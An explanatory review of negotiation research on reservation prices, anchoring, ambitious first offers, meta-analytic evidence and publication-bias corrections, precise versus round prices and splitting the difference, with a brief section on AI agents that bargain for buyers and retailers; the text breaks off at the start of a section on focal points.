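# Anchoring, extreme first offers and splitting the difference in negotiation

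## What a price negotiation consists of

In a price negotiation, a buyer and a seller try to agree on what one will pay the other, usually by trading offers until they settle or one of them walks away. In more than fifty years of experiments, researchers have repeatedly found two patterns. The first number that either side names tends to pull the final price towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Once the two offers are close, the sides often split the difference, settling on a price halfway between them. Both patterns seem to reward whoever opens with an extreme offer.

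### A used piano

Suppose a woman is selling a used piano. A dealer has offered her $600, so she will not sell it to anyone else for less. A man answers her advertisement. He can buy a similar piano at a shop across town for $1,000, so he will not pay her more than that. Her *reservation price*, the worst price she would accept before walking away, is therefore $600, and his is $1,000. Rowe's MIT teaching note, *More Terms in Negotiation*, describes the reservation price as the point at which a party's best alternative to a deal becomes preferable to continuing the negotiation. A reservation price can therefore change even if the piano does not. If the dealer raised his offer to $700, hers would rise to $700 too.

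Both parties gain from a deal at any price between $600 and $1,000. This range is the *bargaining zone*, which textbooks often call the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. Some negotiations have no such zone. If the shop had charged only $550, no price would have suited both parties unless one of them changed their reservation price. When a zone does exist, Harvard's Program on Negotiation advises that the parties do best to settle inside it.

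The width of the zone, $400, is also the *surplus*, the total gain from the deal. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 600 and the buyer gains 1,000 − *p*, which add up to 400 whatever *p* is. Within the zone, the price therefore determines only how the buyer and seller divide the $400. They each get half at a price of $800.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's share of the surplus |
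| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sale at $650 | $50 | $350 | 12.5% |
| Sale at $800 | $200 | $200 | 50% |
| Sale at $950 | $350 | $50 | 87.5% |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | – |

Researchers call a negotiation like this distributive, because every dollar that one side gains is a dollar that the other loses. Adding issues reduces the conflict. If the buyer owns a van and the seller would otherwise have to pay for delivery, he can offer to collect the piano himself, which increases the surplus because it costs him little and saves her a good deal. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, pooled 90 studies and found that first offers had smaller effects as the number and variety of issues increased. Those effects should be easiest to see in a sale where only the price is negotiated.

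Most of the difficulty in negotiating a price comes from the fact that neither the buyer nor the seller knows the other's reservation price. If she knew that he would pay $1,000, she could ask for $990 and wait, and if he knew about the dealer, he could offer $610. Instead, each has to guess from what the other says, and each has a reason to mislead. The standard economic model of bargaining assumes this problem away. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) summarises the model as a game in which two players with complete information take turns proposing a division, and both lose by delay. They should agree at once, on terms that depend on which of them loses less by waiting. A number could hardly anchor anyone in such a game, since the players have nothing left to estimate. Even so, when the economists Ochs and Roth had people play a version of it in 1989, the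 players departed from the prediction. Those who proposed first had a clear advantage, and people turned down offers in a pattern that suggested they cared about fairness as well as money.

### Results other than the price

A negotiation that ends without a deal has reached an *impasse*. Suppose the seller opens at $1,400, and the buyer decides that she is not serious and goes to the shop across town. She sells to the dealer for $600 and he pays the shop $1,000, so each ends up at their reservation price and they lose the $400 they could have shared. An impasse is the right result when there is no bargaining zone, but it can also happen when there is one, as in the piano sale, because neither side can see it.

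Impasses also make negotiation harder to study, because they produce no sale price. A researcher who compares only prices therefore leaves out the negotiations that failed. Petrowsky and colleagues note that earlier research on first offers often excluded impasses, which may have made the offers look more profitable than they were. For example, a seller who gets $950 from some buyers and drives the rest away looks very successful if researchers count only completed sales.

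People also come away from a negotiation with feelings about it, which psychologists call *subjective value*. The usual measure of it comes from Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?* They first asked 103 people, including students, members of the public and professional negotiators, what had mattered to them in past negotiations. The answers fell into 20 categories, which negotiation theorists sorted into four groups: feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship. The piano buyer might be happy with his price but annoyed at how the seller treated him, or he might like her very much but suspect that he had been a pushover.

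These feelings can differ from the financial result, partly because, as Curhan and colleagues point out, a negotiator outside a classroom exercise rarely learns the best deal that the other side would have accepted. A seller who accepts $700 for the piano may go home delighted that she beat the dealer's offer by $100, without knowing that she collected only a quarter of the surplus.

Subjective value can also affect later negotiations. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better about the first round earned more in the second, even after controlling for first-round earnings. Good feelings also predicted whether someone wanted to negotiate with the same person again, while the economic result of the first round did not. This hardly matters in a one-off piano sale between strangers, but for a company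 that buys from the same suppliers every year, it could matter more than the price of any single order.

### Anchoring

An *anchor* is a number that pulls later judgements or offers towards itself. The best-known demonstration is an experiment unrelated to bargaining, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. They asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African, but first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them. According to Orr and Guthrie's *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, the wheel was rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

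The result is striking because the participants had every reason to ignore the wheel. It looked random, and a random number carries no information about the membership of the United Nations. Yet a 55-point difference on the wheel produced a 20-point difference in the answers, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Anchoring is real, but later work suggests that the wheel experiment is less typical than its fame implies, so it is probably not the one to generalise from. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 measurements from the literature and found a large overall effect, a little over 0.8 standard deviations, which stayed large after they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect appeared weaker, or absent, when the anchor was a random number or when people had an incentive to be accurate. *Anchoring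 in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies that asked people how much they would pay for something or accept for it, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

This matters less in negotiation than it might seem, because a first offer is not a random number. The piano seller has owned the instrument and may know what similar ones have sold for. When she asks for $900, a buyer who knows little about pianos learns something and can reasonably raise his estimate of its value. Orr and Guthrie likewise say that a house's list price usually carries real information about the market, and that it is sensible for a buyer to take it into account. They see a danger when a buyer relies too heavily on a relevant number or is influenced by an irrelevant one, as when someone reads about the median home price in Honolulu and then pays too much for a small house in Des Moines.

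A seller's first offer can inform or mislead the buyer, because the seller may know what the item is worth but also profits if the buyer overestimates it. When a buyer pays more for a piano after hearing a high opening price, we can't tell from the price alone whether he learned something true about the piano or was misled by a number the seller picked for its effect.

### Moving first, opening ambitiously and meeting halfway

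Advice on first offers is contradictory. Petrowsky and colleagues cite earlier reviews that recommend going first and making an ambitious offer, and experienced practitioners who say never to make the first offer. Part of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between separate things a negotiator can do.

The *first offer*, or opening offer, is the first price or set of terms that either side proposes. The side that proposes it moves first, even if the offer is a poor one. If the piano seller has no idea what pianos cost and opens at $650, the buyer will accept immediately, and she will have kept only $50 of the $400. If she had waited, he might have opened at $700.

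An *ambitious offer* asks for more than a moderate one would. If $850 would be a moderate opening from the seller, $950 would be ambitious. A counteroffer can also be ambitious, as when a buyer hears $850 and answers with $400. An ambitious offer becomes an *extreme offer* when it goes past the other side's reservation price or past anything its maker could justify. An opening of $1,400 for the piano is extreme on the first ground and almost certainly on the second. An opening of $1,050 is also past the buyer's reservation price, but the seller cannot see that price and so cannot know that her offer is extreme.

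Petrowsky and colleagues measured the effects of timing and ambition separately. For timing, they compared the results of people who moved first with those of people who moved second. For ambition, they took experiments in which the researchers had set the opening offer in advance, some high and some moderate, and compared the resulting prices. They also measured how closely opening offers and final prices were correlated when negotiators chose their own openings. This is more realistic but weaker evidence of cause, since a seller with a better piano will both ask for more and get more. Moving first and opening ambitiously both increased what the negotiator claimed in completed deals, but ambition had a considerably larger effect.

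Meeting halfway is different again, because it is a way to end a negotiation and requires no error of judgement. Suppose the seller opens at $950, the buyer answers $650, and they settle at the midpoint, $800, which happens to split the surplus equally. If she had opened at $1,050 and he had still answered $650, the midpoint would have been $850, and he would have paid $50 more for a piano he valued exactly as before. Her offer would not have anchored him, since his counteroffer stayed the same. He would have paid the extra $50 because they used a rule that felt fair, even though she chose one of the two offers it averaged. The midpoint between two offers matches the midpoint of the bargaining zone only by luck.

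In a real sale, anchoring and splitting the difference can combine to raise the price. A high opening price may lead the buyer to make a higher counteroffer, and the parties then settle midway between two higher numbers. It is therefore hard to tell from the final price alone which effect raised it. The distinction matters in practice because a buyer who has learned to distrust the first number he hears may still think it only fair to meet in the middle.

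### Software that bargains with people

Until recently, a person nearly always made the first offer. Now an AI agent may make it for a *principal*, the person or organisation it represents, in a negotiation with a *counterpart*, the other party. Walmart uses a chatbot from the company Pactum to buy things such as office supplies and shopping carts. Walmart specifies its budget and needs, and the software then works out deals with human suppliers, according to CWI's *Negotiating with a robot*. It has handled 2,000 of them simultaneously, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Fu and colleagues include Nibble in their list of retail systems, a bot that let customers of the clothing retailer ASOS haggle over prices.

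Shoppers use such agents too. Cheng Zijiao (2026) reported in the *Beijing News* in November that people in China were using Alibaba's assistant Qwen to haggle with shops' customer service staff. One user posted screenshots in which Qwen got the price of a handmade iron pan lowered from 210 yuan to 180, mostly by wishing the shop owner prosperity and asking again. At least one shop put up a notice asking customers to stop.

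Good wishes and persistence are very different from an extreme opening offer. But an agent could make extreme offers in thousands of conversations at once, at almost no cost, and many of the people it negotiates with will never have heard of anchoring. It is unclear whether this would get better prices from them or mostly produce impasses and bad feeling. If it does work, it is also unclear whether an agent should refuse to do it, even when its principal would profit.

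## How much first offers move final prices

In the best-known experiment on first offers, MBA students negotiated the sale of a pharmaceutical plant in pairs, one as the buyer and one as the seller, with price as the only issue. The social psychologists Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler, who described the experiment in *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), told the buyer to make the first offer in some pairs and the seller in others. *Focusing on the small things*, by Martin, Goldstein and Cialdini, reports that the plant sold for an average of $19.7 million when the buyer opened and $24.8 million when the seller did.

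Changing who went first moved the price by $5.1 million, about a quarter of the lower price. In a later version of the exercise, run by Petrowsky and colleagues, the buyer could pay at most $25 million. If the 2001 buyers had the same limit, those who waited for the seller's offer paid almost as much as they could. Oesch and Galinsky write in *First offers in negotiations* that in the control conditions of these experiments, first offers accounted for more than half of the variance in final prices from one pair to the next.

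The three experiments in the 2001 paper had samples of 38, 32 and 40. Other researchers have since found a similar advantage for first movers, including in Thailand, but a few small experiments are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

### The first attempt at an average

Orr and Guthrie made the first systematic estimate in 2005, combining 19 results from 16 articles. They included only simulated negotiations, nearly all of them face to face, and excluded surveys in which people just reacted to a hypothetical offer. The correlation between the opening number and the final price averaged 0.497, and none of the 19 results was below 0.30. The average correlation squared is 0.247, which means the opening number accounted for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes.

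They also write that each extra dollar in the opening offer goes with about fifty cents in the final price, but this doesn't follow from the correlation. A correlation measures how closely two numbers move together. To convert it to cents per dollar, you have to multiply it by the standard deviation of final prices (a measure of their typical distance from the average) and divide by the standard deviation of opening offers. If opening offers for used pianos had a standard deviation of $200 and final prices had one of $50, a correlation of 0.497 would mean about 12 cents per dollar. The fifty-cent figure would be right only if final prices varied as much as opening offers, which seems unlikely because reservation prices limit where a deal can land.

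Orr and Guthrie also worried about missing studies, since researchers who find no effect often don't publish. They found only one unpublished study. They calculated that it would take 113 studies with no effect to make their average statistically insignificant, but an average can shrink a lot and still be significant. Nineteen such studies, if similar in size to the published ones, would have halved it.

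### Ninety studies together

Twenty years later, Petrowsky and colleagues had far more research to combine. They screened 4,175 search results and kept 60 articles, which contained 90 studies, 374 effects and 16,334 participants. The tasks ranged from buying a car to negotiating a salary. Orr and Guthrie had included some anchors that were not first offers, but Petrowsky and colleagues excluded random numbers and third-party estimates.

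To put results in dollars, euros and points on one scale, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average results of the two groups, *s* is the standard deviation within the groups, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If piano prices have a standard deviation of $100, a *g* of 0.42 means a difference of $42, but if their standard deviation is $20, the same *g* means $8.40. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

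In the table below, a positive number is good for the person who makes the offer. The confidence interval shows the uncertainty in the average effect. The last column shows how much the true effect varies between settings, as a range that should contain about 80% of individual effects.

| Comparison | Studies | Effects | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval | 80% range of effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
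| Value claimed: moving first against moving second | 28 | 80 | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.65 | −0.32 to 1.16 |
| Value claimed: correlation with size of first offer | 34 | 53 | 1.56 (*r* = 0.62) | 1.19 to 1.92 | 0.29 to 2.83 |
| Value claimed: ambitious against moderate first offer | 38 | 187 | 1.14 | 0.73 to 1.55 | −0.12 to 2.40 |
| Reaching a deal at all | 7 | 13 | −0.42 | −0.73 to −0.11 | −0.83 to −0.01 |
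| Recipient's subjective value | 15 | 41 | −0.40 | −0.53 to −0.26 | −0.64 to −0.17 |

Petrowsky and colleagues translate the effect size of 0.42 for moving first to mean that 60 out of 100 negotiators benefit from it. The baseline is 50, which the same formula gives when there is no effect. For ambition, the figure is 75.

Ambitious openings led to more impasses. The effect size, a *g* of −0.42, corresponds to roughly a doubling of the odds. (The usual conversion multiplies *g* by π/√3 to get the logarithm of the odds ratio.) If moderate openings ended in impasse one time in five, ambitious ones would do so about one time in three. *Starting high and ending with nothing* (2012) reports two experiments in which extreme first offers offended recipients and caused them to walk away.

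In a 1980 study by Bateman, opening at $7.00 rather than $6.70 led to better deals for the person making the offer (*g* = 1.49), but also to more impasses (*g* = −0.73).

Recipients who did make a deal tended to feel worse about it or about the other side. For example, Bhatia and Gunia (2018) compared opening offers of $12,000 and $11,000 with 415 participants. The higher offer led to higher counteroffers (an effect of 0.53), but recipients rated the person who made it as less benevolent and more manipulative (effects between −0.41 and −0.62).

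### Correcting for unpublished results

Journals publish significant results more readily than null ones, so an average of published studies is likely to be too high. Nobody can count the missing studies directly. Researchers instead look for traces that selection would leave in the published ones, and some methods also estimate what the average would have been without it. Petrowsky and colleagues applied seven of these methods. Their results for the value that negotiators claimed were:

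| Method | Moving first | Correlation | Ambition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.42 | 1.56 | 1.14 |
| TESSPSST | bias found | bias found | bias found |
| 3PSM | −0.03 (not significant) | no bias found | no bias found |
| RoBMA | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.82 | 0.56 (not significant) |
| *p*-curve | no bias found | no bias found | no bias found |
| PET-PEESE | −0.13 (not significant) | 1.44 | 0.32 |
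| Trim-and-fill | 0.32 | no bias found | no bias found |
| Egger's test | no bias found | bias found | bias found |

TESSPSST compares the share of significant results with the share expected if results had not been selected. All three effects had too many significant results, but the method cannot estimate the corrected average. 3PSM can estimate it by modelling a lower chance of publication for results that are not significant. RoBMA averages 36 models, only some of which assume bias.

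The *p*-curve is mainly a test for a different problem, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result becomes significant. This practice would leave many results just under the significance threshold, but Petrowsky and colleagues found no such pattern.

The last three methods rely on the relationship between a study's precision and its result. If small studies with weak effects go unpublished, the small studies that remain will show larger effects than the big ones. Egger's test checks for this pattern, trim-and-fill adds the studies that seem to be missing, and PET-PEESE extrapolates to the effect expected in a perfectly precise study. All three can be unreliable when true effects vary a lot, as they do here.

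The evidence that moving first gives an advantage is weak after correction for publication bias. Three of the four corrected estimates are close to zero or slightly negative. The only one that stays clearly positive, 0.32, comes from trim-and-fill, one of the less reliable methods for these data. The 3PSM estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.40, so the results don't show that moving first has no effect. But they don't give good grounds for advising people always to move first.

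A small average advantage from moving first would also make sense, because some first movers in these experiments opened timidly, and a timid first offer can pull the price against the person who makes it.

The evidence that ambitious first offers have an effect is stronger, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates range from 0.32 to the original 1.14, and the interval from robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), −0.02 to 1.19, just includes zero. The same team's two preregistered experiments, with 2,121 people, also support the effect, as higher opening offers again drew higher counteroffers. The correlation stays large under every method.

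For impasses and subjective value, only one of the 14 tests pointed to bias, and it changed the subjective-value figure only from −0.40 to −0.34. But only seven studies covered impasses, so the tests could easily have missed bias there.

### Why the largest number is the least useful

The correlation of 0.62 is the most robust of the three results on price, but it doesn't show what would happen if a negotiator asked for more, because sellers of better pianos both ask for more and get more. In a classroom exercise, everyone sells the same plant, so differences in quality cannot explain the result, but the sellers themselves still differ. Oesch and Galinsky report that negotiators who focus on the price they hope for make more extreme first offers than those who focus on the worst price they would accept. A seller who focuses on the price she hopes for probably also concedes more slowly, which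 may account for some of her higher price.

Experiments on ambition avoid the problem if they randomly assign some buyers to hear a high price and others a moderate one, since stubbornness and quality should then be about equal in the two groups. But the size of the effect depends on the prices the researchers choose.

Some of the studies that Petrowsky and colleagues list are extreme cases. In one by Leib and colleagues (2018), participants read a scenario and made a counteroffer. Openings of $350,000 and $150,000 produced a *g* of 9.17, while openings of $250,200 and $249,800 produced 0.15. Across all the experiments on ambition, each additional 1% between the two openings added about 0.045 to *g*. At that rate, openings about 25% apart would produce the average *g* of 1.14. A piano seller choosing between $850 and $950, which are about 12% apart, should expect an effect of roughly 0.53,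 less than half the average.

Raising a first offer has less effect once the offer is already high. In an experiment by Maaravi and Segal (2022), raising it from $9,000 to $15,000 had a very large effect on counteroffers (an effect size of 3.83), but raising it by another $6,000, to $21,000, had little further effect (0.36).

### Deals with several issues

Petrowsky and colleagues pooled all three measures of value claimed and found an average effect of 1.17 with one issue, 0.35 with two and 0.71 with three or more. Because the effect doesn't decline steadily and only five studies had exactly two issues, it is safer to conclude only that effects are larger with one issue than with several. Only three of the studies of ambitious offers involved more than one issue.

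One reason for the weaker effects is that an offer covering several issues can reveal what the person making it wants. The Association for Psychological Science's *When to Make the First Move* describes a version of the plant sale, run by David Loschelder and colleagues, in which the MBA students also had to agree on a date for handing over the plant. Some pairs had opposing interests over the date. In this kind of exercise, other pairs want the same date without knowing it. If the seller opens by proposing a date that suits the buyer, the buyer can pretend to dislike it and demand a lower price for accepting it.

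Revealing priorities in a first offer can turn the first-mover advantage into a disadvantage. In a three-issue experiment by Loschelder and colleagues (2016), first movers did better than second movers when their offers revealed nothing about their priorities (an effect of 0.66). They did much worse when their offers revealed their priorities and the negotiators cared mainly about their own outcomes (−1.58). The second result comes from a sample of only 25, so its exact size is unreliable.

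### The spread between studies

Even among similar negotiations, results vary widely. For ambitious offers, Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that 97% of the variation between results comes from real differences in the effect and 3% from chance differences in who took part. The number and type of issues being negotiated explained little of this variation. For moving first, the 80% range runs from −0.32 to 1.16, so a negotiator who goes first could plausibly gain a lot, gain nothing or lose a little. Cotter and Henley's 2008 study contributed ten results, each with a sample of more than 300. The first favoured first movers, and the other nine slightly favoured second movers.

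The first mover's knowledge probably explains some of the spread. Columbia Business School's *Surprising secret behind negotiating win* quotes Galinsky's advice that going first works best for someone who knows what the item is worth to the market, to the other side and to themselves. The Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* gives the example of a job candidate, who is usually wise to wait because the recruiter usually knows more about what the employer can pay.

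### Evidence from classrooms and laboratories

Of the 374 effects, 366 came from laboratory experiments, classroom exercises or written scenarios. In some of the scenarios, participants only read an offer and wrote down a counteroffer, which Petrowsky and colleagues treated as the final price. They found that including these counteroffers did not change the averages. Field data are rare. The most notable come from *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 26 million eBay negotiations.

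Of the 90 studies, 77 used Western samples and only six were preregistered. All but 17 of the effects came from one-off encounters, where a resentful counterpart has no later chance to refuse a deal or bargain harder. The subjective-value result suggests that such resentment is common, but one-off experiments can't measure how it affects later negotiations.

For anyone considering an ambitious first offer, the most serious gap in the evidence is probably the lack of data on impasses. Only seven of the 90 studies had a usable result on them, so the estimated gain in price rests on far more data than the estimated risk of losing the deal. Max Bazerman, a negotiation scholar at Harvard Business School, also notes that people in experiments may be more eager to reach agreement than real negotiators, according to the Program on Negotiation. A student playing the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant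 has come to class to negotiate and has nowhere else to buy one, while a man who wants a piano can go to another shop. Ambitious offers may therefore drive away more real buyers than the experiments suggest.

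## Why a first offer moves the other side

Higher opening offers usually bring higher counteroffers, but researchers still disagree about why. Only 11 of the 90 studies that Petrowsky and colleagues combined measured any psychological mechanism. The reason matters to the person receiving the offer, who would benefit from ignoring a number that only distorts judgement but not one that carries useful information.

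### Stopping the adjustment too early

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon, which psychologists call insufficient adjustment. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version as a loop in which a person checks whether a number seems plausible, moves away from it if it doesn't, and checks again until one does.

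Suppose the buyer thinks the piano could be worth anything from $700 to $850. If the seller opens at $950, he works down from there and stops at $850, the first figure that seems plausible. If she opens at $600, he works up and stops at $700. He has the same information about the piano in both cases, but his estimates differ by $150.

If this is how anchoring works, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor, because they have less time to move away from it. Röseler and colleagues looked for this pattern in four preregistered studies with 898 people and never found it. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was half or twice the true length. The high figures raised their estimates by an average of 1,567 km, but a two-minute limit made no significant difference.

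The evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. People with the two-minute limit didn't report feeling more hurried than people without one. Most of them got through only 12 to 17 of the 30 rivers, so they seem to have spent about as long on each river as the others did. The anchoring effect mostly disappeared in two of the four studies, which used unusual response formats, so we can learn little from those two about how time changes it. Some evidence does favour adjustment. In an experiment by Frech and others, cited by Röseler and colleagues, people recorded each step of their thinking about a price negotiation, and they moved away from the anchor in one direction, in smaller and smaller steps.

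### Recalling facts that fit the number

Galinsky and Mussweiler explained their plant-sale results by *selective accessibility*, the idea that an anchor brings to mind facts that support it. Oesch and Galinsky give the example of people valuing a car, who think more readily of its luxury features, reliability and low mileage after hearing a high price. Similarly, a piano buyer might think about the tone after hearing $950, but about the scratched lid after hearing $500.

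This account predicts that an anchor will have no effect if people would have thought of the same facts without it. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reported results that fit the prediction. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, repeated an experiment from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* and found no evidence for the mechanism. Röseler and colleagues now consider the theory falsified, and the papers they cite against it include a later one by Bahník. This is a problem for negotiation researchers, who have relied heavily on selective accessibility.

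### Learning from the offer

A buyer may also respond to a first offer because it gives him information about the seller. In *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, de Haan and Linde (2022) point out that a high opening price can be evidence that the seller values the item highly, has a good alternative or is willing to bargain hard. A seller with another buyer waiting, for example, can risk losing this one by opening high.

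Suppose the buyer thinks the piano seller's reservation price is equally likely to be $600 or $800. He believes that 80% of sellers with the higher reservation price would open at $950, compared with 40% of those with the lower one. If she opens at $950, Bayes' rule gives the probability that her reservation price is $800:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

The buyer's average estimate of the seller's reservation price rises from $700 to about $733, which is a good reason to offer more. An observer would see a high opening followed by a higher counteroffer, as with anchoring, but the buyer has made no mistake. Raising his offer would be a mistake if sellers opened at $950 whatever their reservation prices, because he could then learn nothing about those prices from the opening.

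People do sometimes learn from offers, as they did in the experiments in *The first-mover disadvantage* when an opening revealed a shared preference.

To separate learning from anchoring, de Haan and Linde had sellers propose a price that the buyer could only accept or refuse. Each seller first saw a number chosen by a random device, by the buyer, or by a third person who stood to gain when the buyer did. The numbers had similar effects wherever they came from. If sellers had been learning from them, a number from a buyer who knew his own valuation should have moved them more than a random one. Sellers who responded more strongly also tended to be more susceptible to anchors in a separate estimation task.

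This is good evidence that a number can anchor people even when it comes from an opponent they have reason to distrust. It fits less well with *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which found weak effects, or none, from random anchors. The experiment tested only whether sellers drew conclusions about the buyer's valuation and strategy. People may also learn about the item itself from an offer, as when a piano buyer takes the seller's price as a sign of the piano's quality.

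### Testing the explanations together

Petrowsky and colleagues compared these explanations in their two preregistered online experiments with American participants. In one, 1,052 people played the buyer of the pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million, all but the first above the buyer's limit. In the other, 1,069 people negotiated several issues in the purchase of a café.

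After seeing the seller's opening offer, participants estimated the chance of an impasse and answered four questions about their relationship with the seller, which measured subjective value. Then they made a counteroffer. A scripted seller rejected anything below the opening price and asked for more. The exchange ended when the buyer met that price or had made four counteroffers. The researchers used the last counteroffer as a substitute for a final price.

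The table shows the average change in each outcome, in standard deviations, when the opening rose by one level. For the plant, one level is $5 million.

| Outcome | Plant (price only) | Café (several issues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First counteroffer | +0.32 | +0.22 |
| Final counteroffer | +0.50 | +0.38 |
| Expected chance of impasse | +0.40 | +0.34 |
| Subjective value | −0.43 | −0.39 |

Higher openings led buyers to offer more, but also to expect more impasses and to feel worse about the relationship. Counteroffers rose significantly less in the café sale than in the plant sale. The two sales did not differ significantly on expected impasse or subjective value.

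The experiment's design partly explains the effect on final counteroffers. A buyer who heard $21 million had no reason to offer more than that. One who heard $31 million had some reason to keep raising his offer, up to his $25 million limit, because the scripted seller never conceded anything.

At the end, participants rated statements about each possible mechanism. One statement for selective accessibility was "The first offer made me think of the plant's upsides and benefits." Participants also rated whether it had felt wrong to move farther from the seller's offer, which tested for insufficient adjustment. Buyers who agreed more with such statements made higher counteroffers. But higher openings lowered agreement with both sets of statements, the opposite of what the theories predict.

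Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that people judged their adjustment by its absolute size. A buyer who answers $36 million with $22 million has moved $14 million, which may feel like plenty even if the opening raised his offer. This seems plausible, and it would mean that the questions were a poor measure of insufficient adjustment. Higher openings also made buyers report fewer favourable thoughts about the plant, perhaps because the price angered them. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in the researchers' abstract that selective accessibility drove the effect on counteroffers.

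Perceived power fits the results on counteroffers better. Higher openings made the seller seem more powerful, and buyers who saw the seller as powerful offered more. In an analysis comparing the mechanisms as predictors, power accounted for 44% of the explained variation in final counteroffers for the plant, but only 12% for the café. Anger mattered little for counteroffers but was the strongest predictor of both subjective value and expected impasse, where it accounted for 42% of the explained variation for the plant and 52% for the café.

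An opening offer may therefore raise the price and damage the relationship through different mechanisms, but the evidence for the mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for the effects. Petrowsky and colleagues asked about the mechanisms last so that the questions would not influence the bargaining. By then, participants had bargained with a seller who would not move, so they may have been reacting to the refusals as well as to the opening offer. People may also explain their behaviour to themselves afterwards, for example by deciding that a seller to whom they offered a lot must have been powerful, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. The estimates of impasse and the relationship ratings don't have this problem, because participants gave them before making any counteroffer.

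### Precise and round numbers

A seller who wants $1,400 for a bicycle may set a stronger anchor by asking for a more precise $1,385, even though that price is lower. In *Precise offers are potent anchors*, Mason, Lee and colleagues (2013) asked 280 people to imagine haggling over bangles in Istanbul's Grand Bazaar. Counteroffers averaged $9.54 below an opening price of $20, but only $8.17 below an opening price of $19 or $21.

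In live negotiations over a car, sellers likewise moved less from a precise opening than from a round one. The final prices were much closer together. Buyers who opened with a precise number paid $12,932 on average and those who opened with a round one paid $13,022, but the difference was not statistically significant. The buyers with precise numbers had also opened more generously, which explains part of the sellers' smaller adjustment. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that precision gets a better price.

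One explanation for the effect is that a precise number makes people think in smaller units. A buyer who hears $1,400 may adjust downward in steps of $100, while one who hears $1,385 may use steps of $5 or $10. The other explanation is that a precise number suggests the person making the offer has done some research. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The too-much precision effect*, compared the two explanations by showing a house listing to 230 amateurs and 223 estate agents. The price was always about €980,000, but the number of precise digits ranged from two to eight (€978,781.63).

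Amateurs were willing to pay more as the number of precise digits increased. Estate agents were too, but only up to about five digits, where the fitted curve for them peaks. Beyond that, extra precision lowered what they would pay. The seller's apparent competence explained both patterns. An estate agent probably takes a house price that ends in 63 cents as a sign that the seller doesn't know how houses are sold. The researchers also used the precision of people's own counteroffers as a sign of thinking in smaller units, but this didn't explain the patterns.

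Precision can also keep people from negotiating at all. *Too precise to pursue* (Lee, Loschelder and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of the researchers advised a colleague to list his flat at a very precise price, something like $454,963, and nobody made an offer. In the paper's first experiment, 201 MBA students had time to negotiate with only one of two similar event venues. 82% chose the venue asking $22,000 over the one asking $21,947, apparently because they expected it to lower its price further. They guessed that it would accept no less than about $19,110, compared with about $20,470 for the other venue.

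The round price always appeared on the left in that experiment, which may have exaggerated the preference. When Lee and colleagues varied the order in a second experiment, 43% chose the more precise price. The share fell from 53% for the least precise version to 36% for the most precise. A further experiment suggests that extreme openings put people off by causing offence, while precise ones do so by making the negotiator seem inflexible.

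A precise price makes a seller seem less flexible than a round one does, and this impression is often correct. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of bargaining exchanges on eBay. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower than items at nearby precise prices, but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Sellers who used round prices were also more willing to accept a given offer.

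Backus and colleagues tested whether round-priced items were simply worse in ways that buyers could see and researchers couldn't. They used British listings that also appeared on eBay's American site. British buyers saw a round price in pounds, while Americans saw the same item at a precise price in dollars because eBay converted the currency automatically. Comparing the two groups' behavior separated the effect of the round number from differences between the items, and the effect remained.

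On this account, if the seller asks $1,400 for the bicycle, buyers will expect her to come down, so she will get lower offers but have a better chance of a sale. Asking $1,385 suits her if she can wait. A buyer who offers less in reply to $1,400 may just have noticed how people who use round numbers tend to bargain, without having any bias about the numbers themselves.

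## Splitting the difference and how it can be exploited

Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, found that people bargaining on eBay often proposed a price halfway between the last two offers. Since each side chooses one of those offers, they suggest that it would be profitable to "engineer extreme reference points in one's favor". They didn't test the idea. Whether it would work depends on how often people split the difference, and on whether they still do so when one offer is extreme.

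### Why people stop in the middle

The piano buyer and seller would both rather trade at any price between $600 and $1,000 than not trade at all. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* treats this as the typical bargaining problem, in which people disagree about which agreement is best but share an interest in avoiding a disagreement that would hurt them both. Neither has a good argument for $790 over $810. To reach a deal, they need a price at which each expects the other to stop bargaining.

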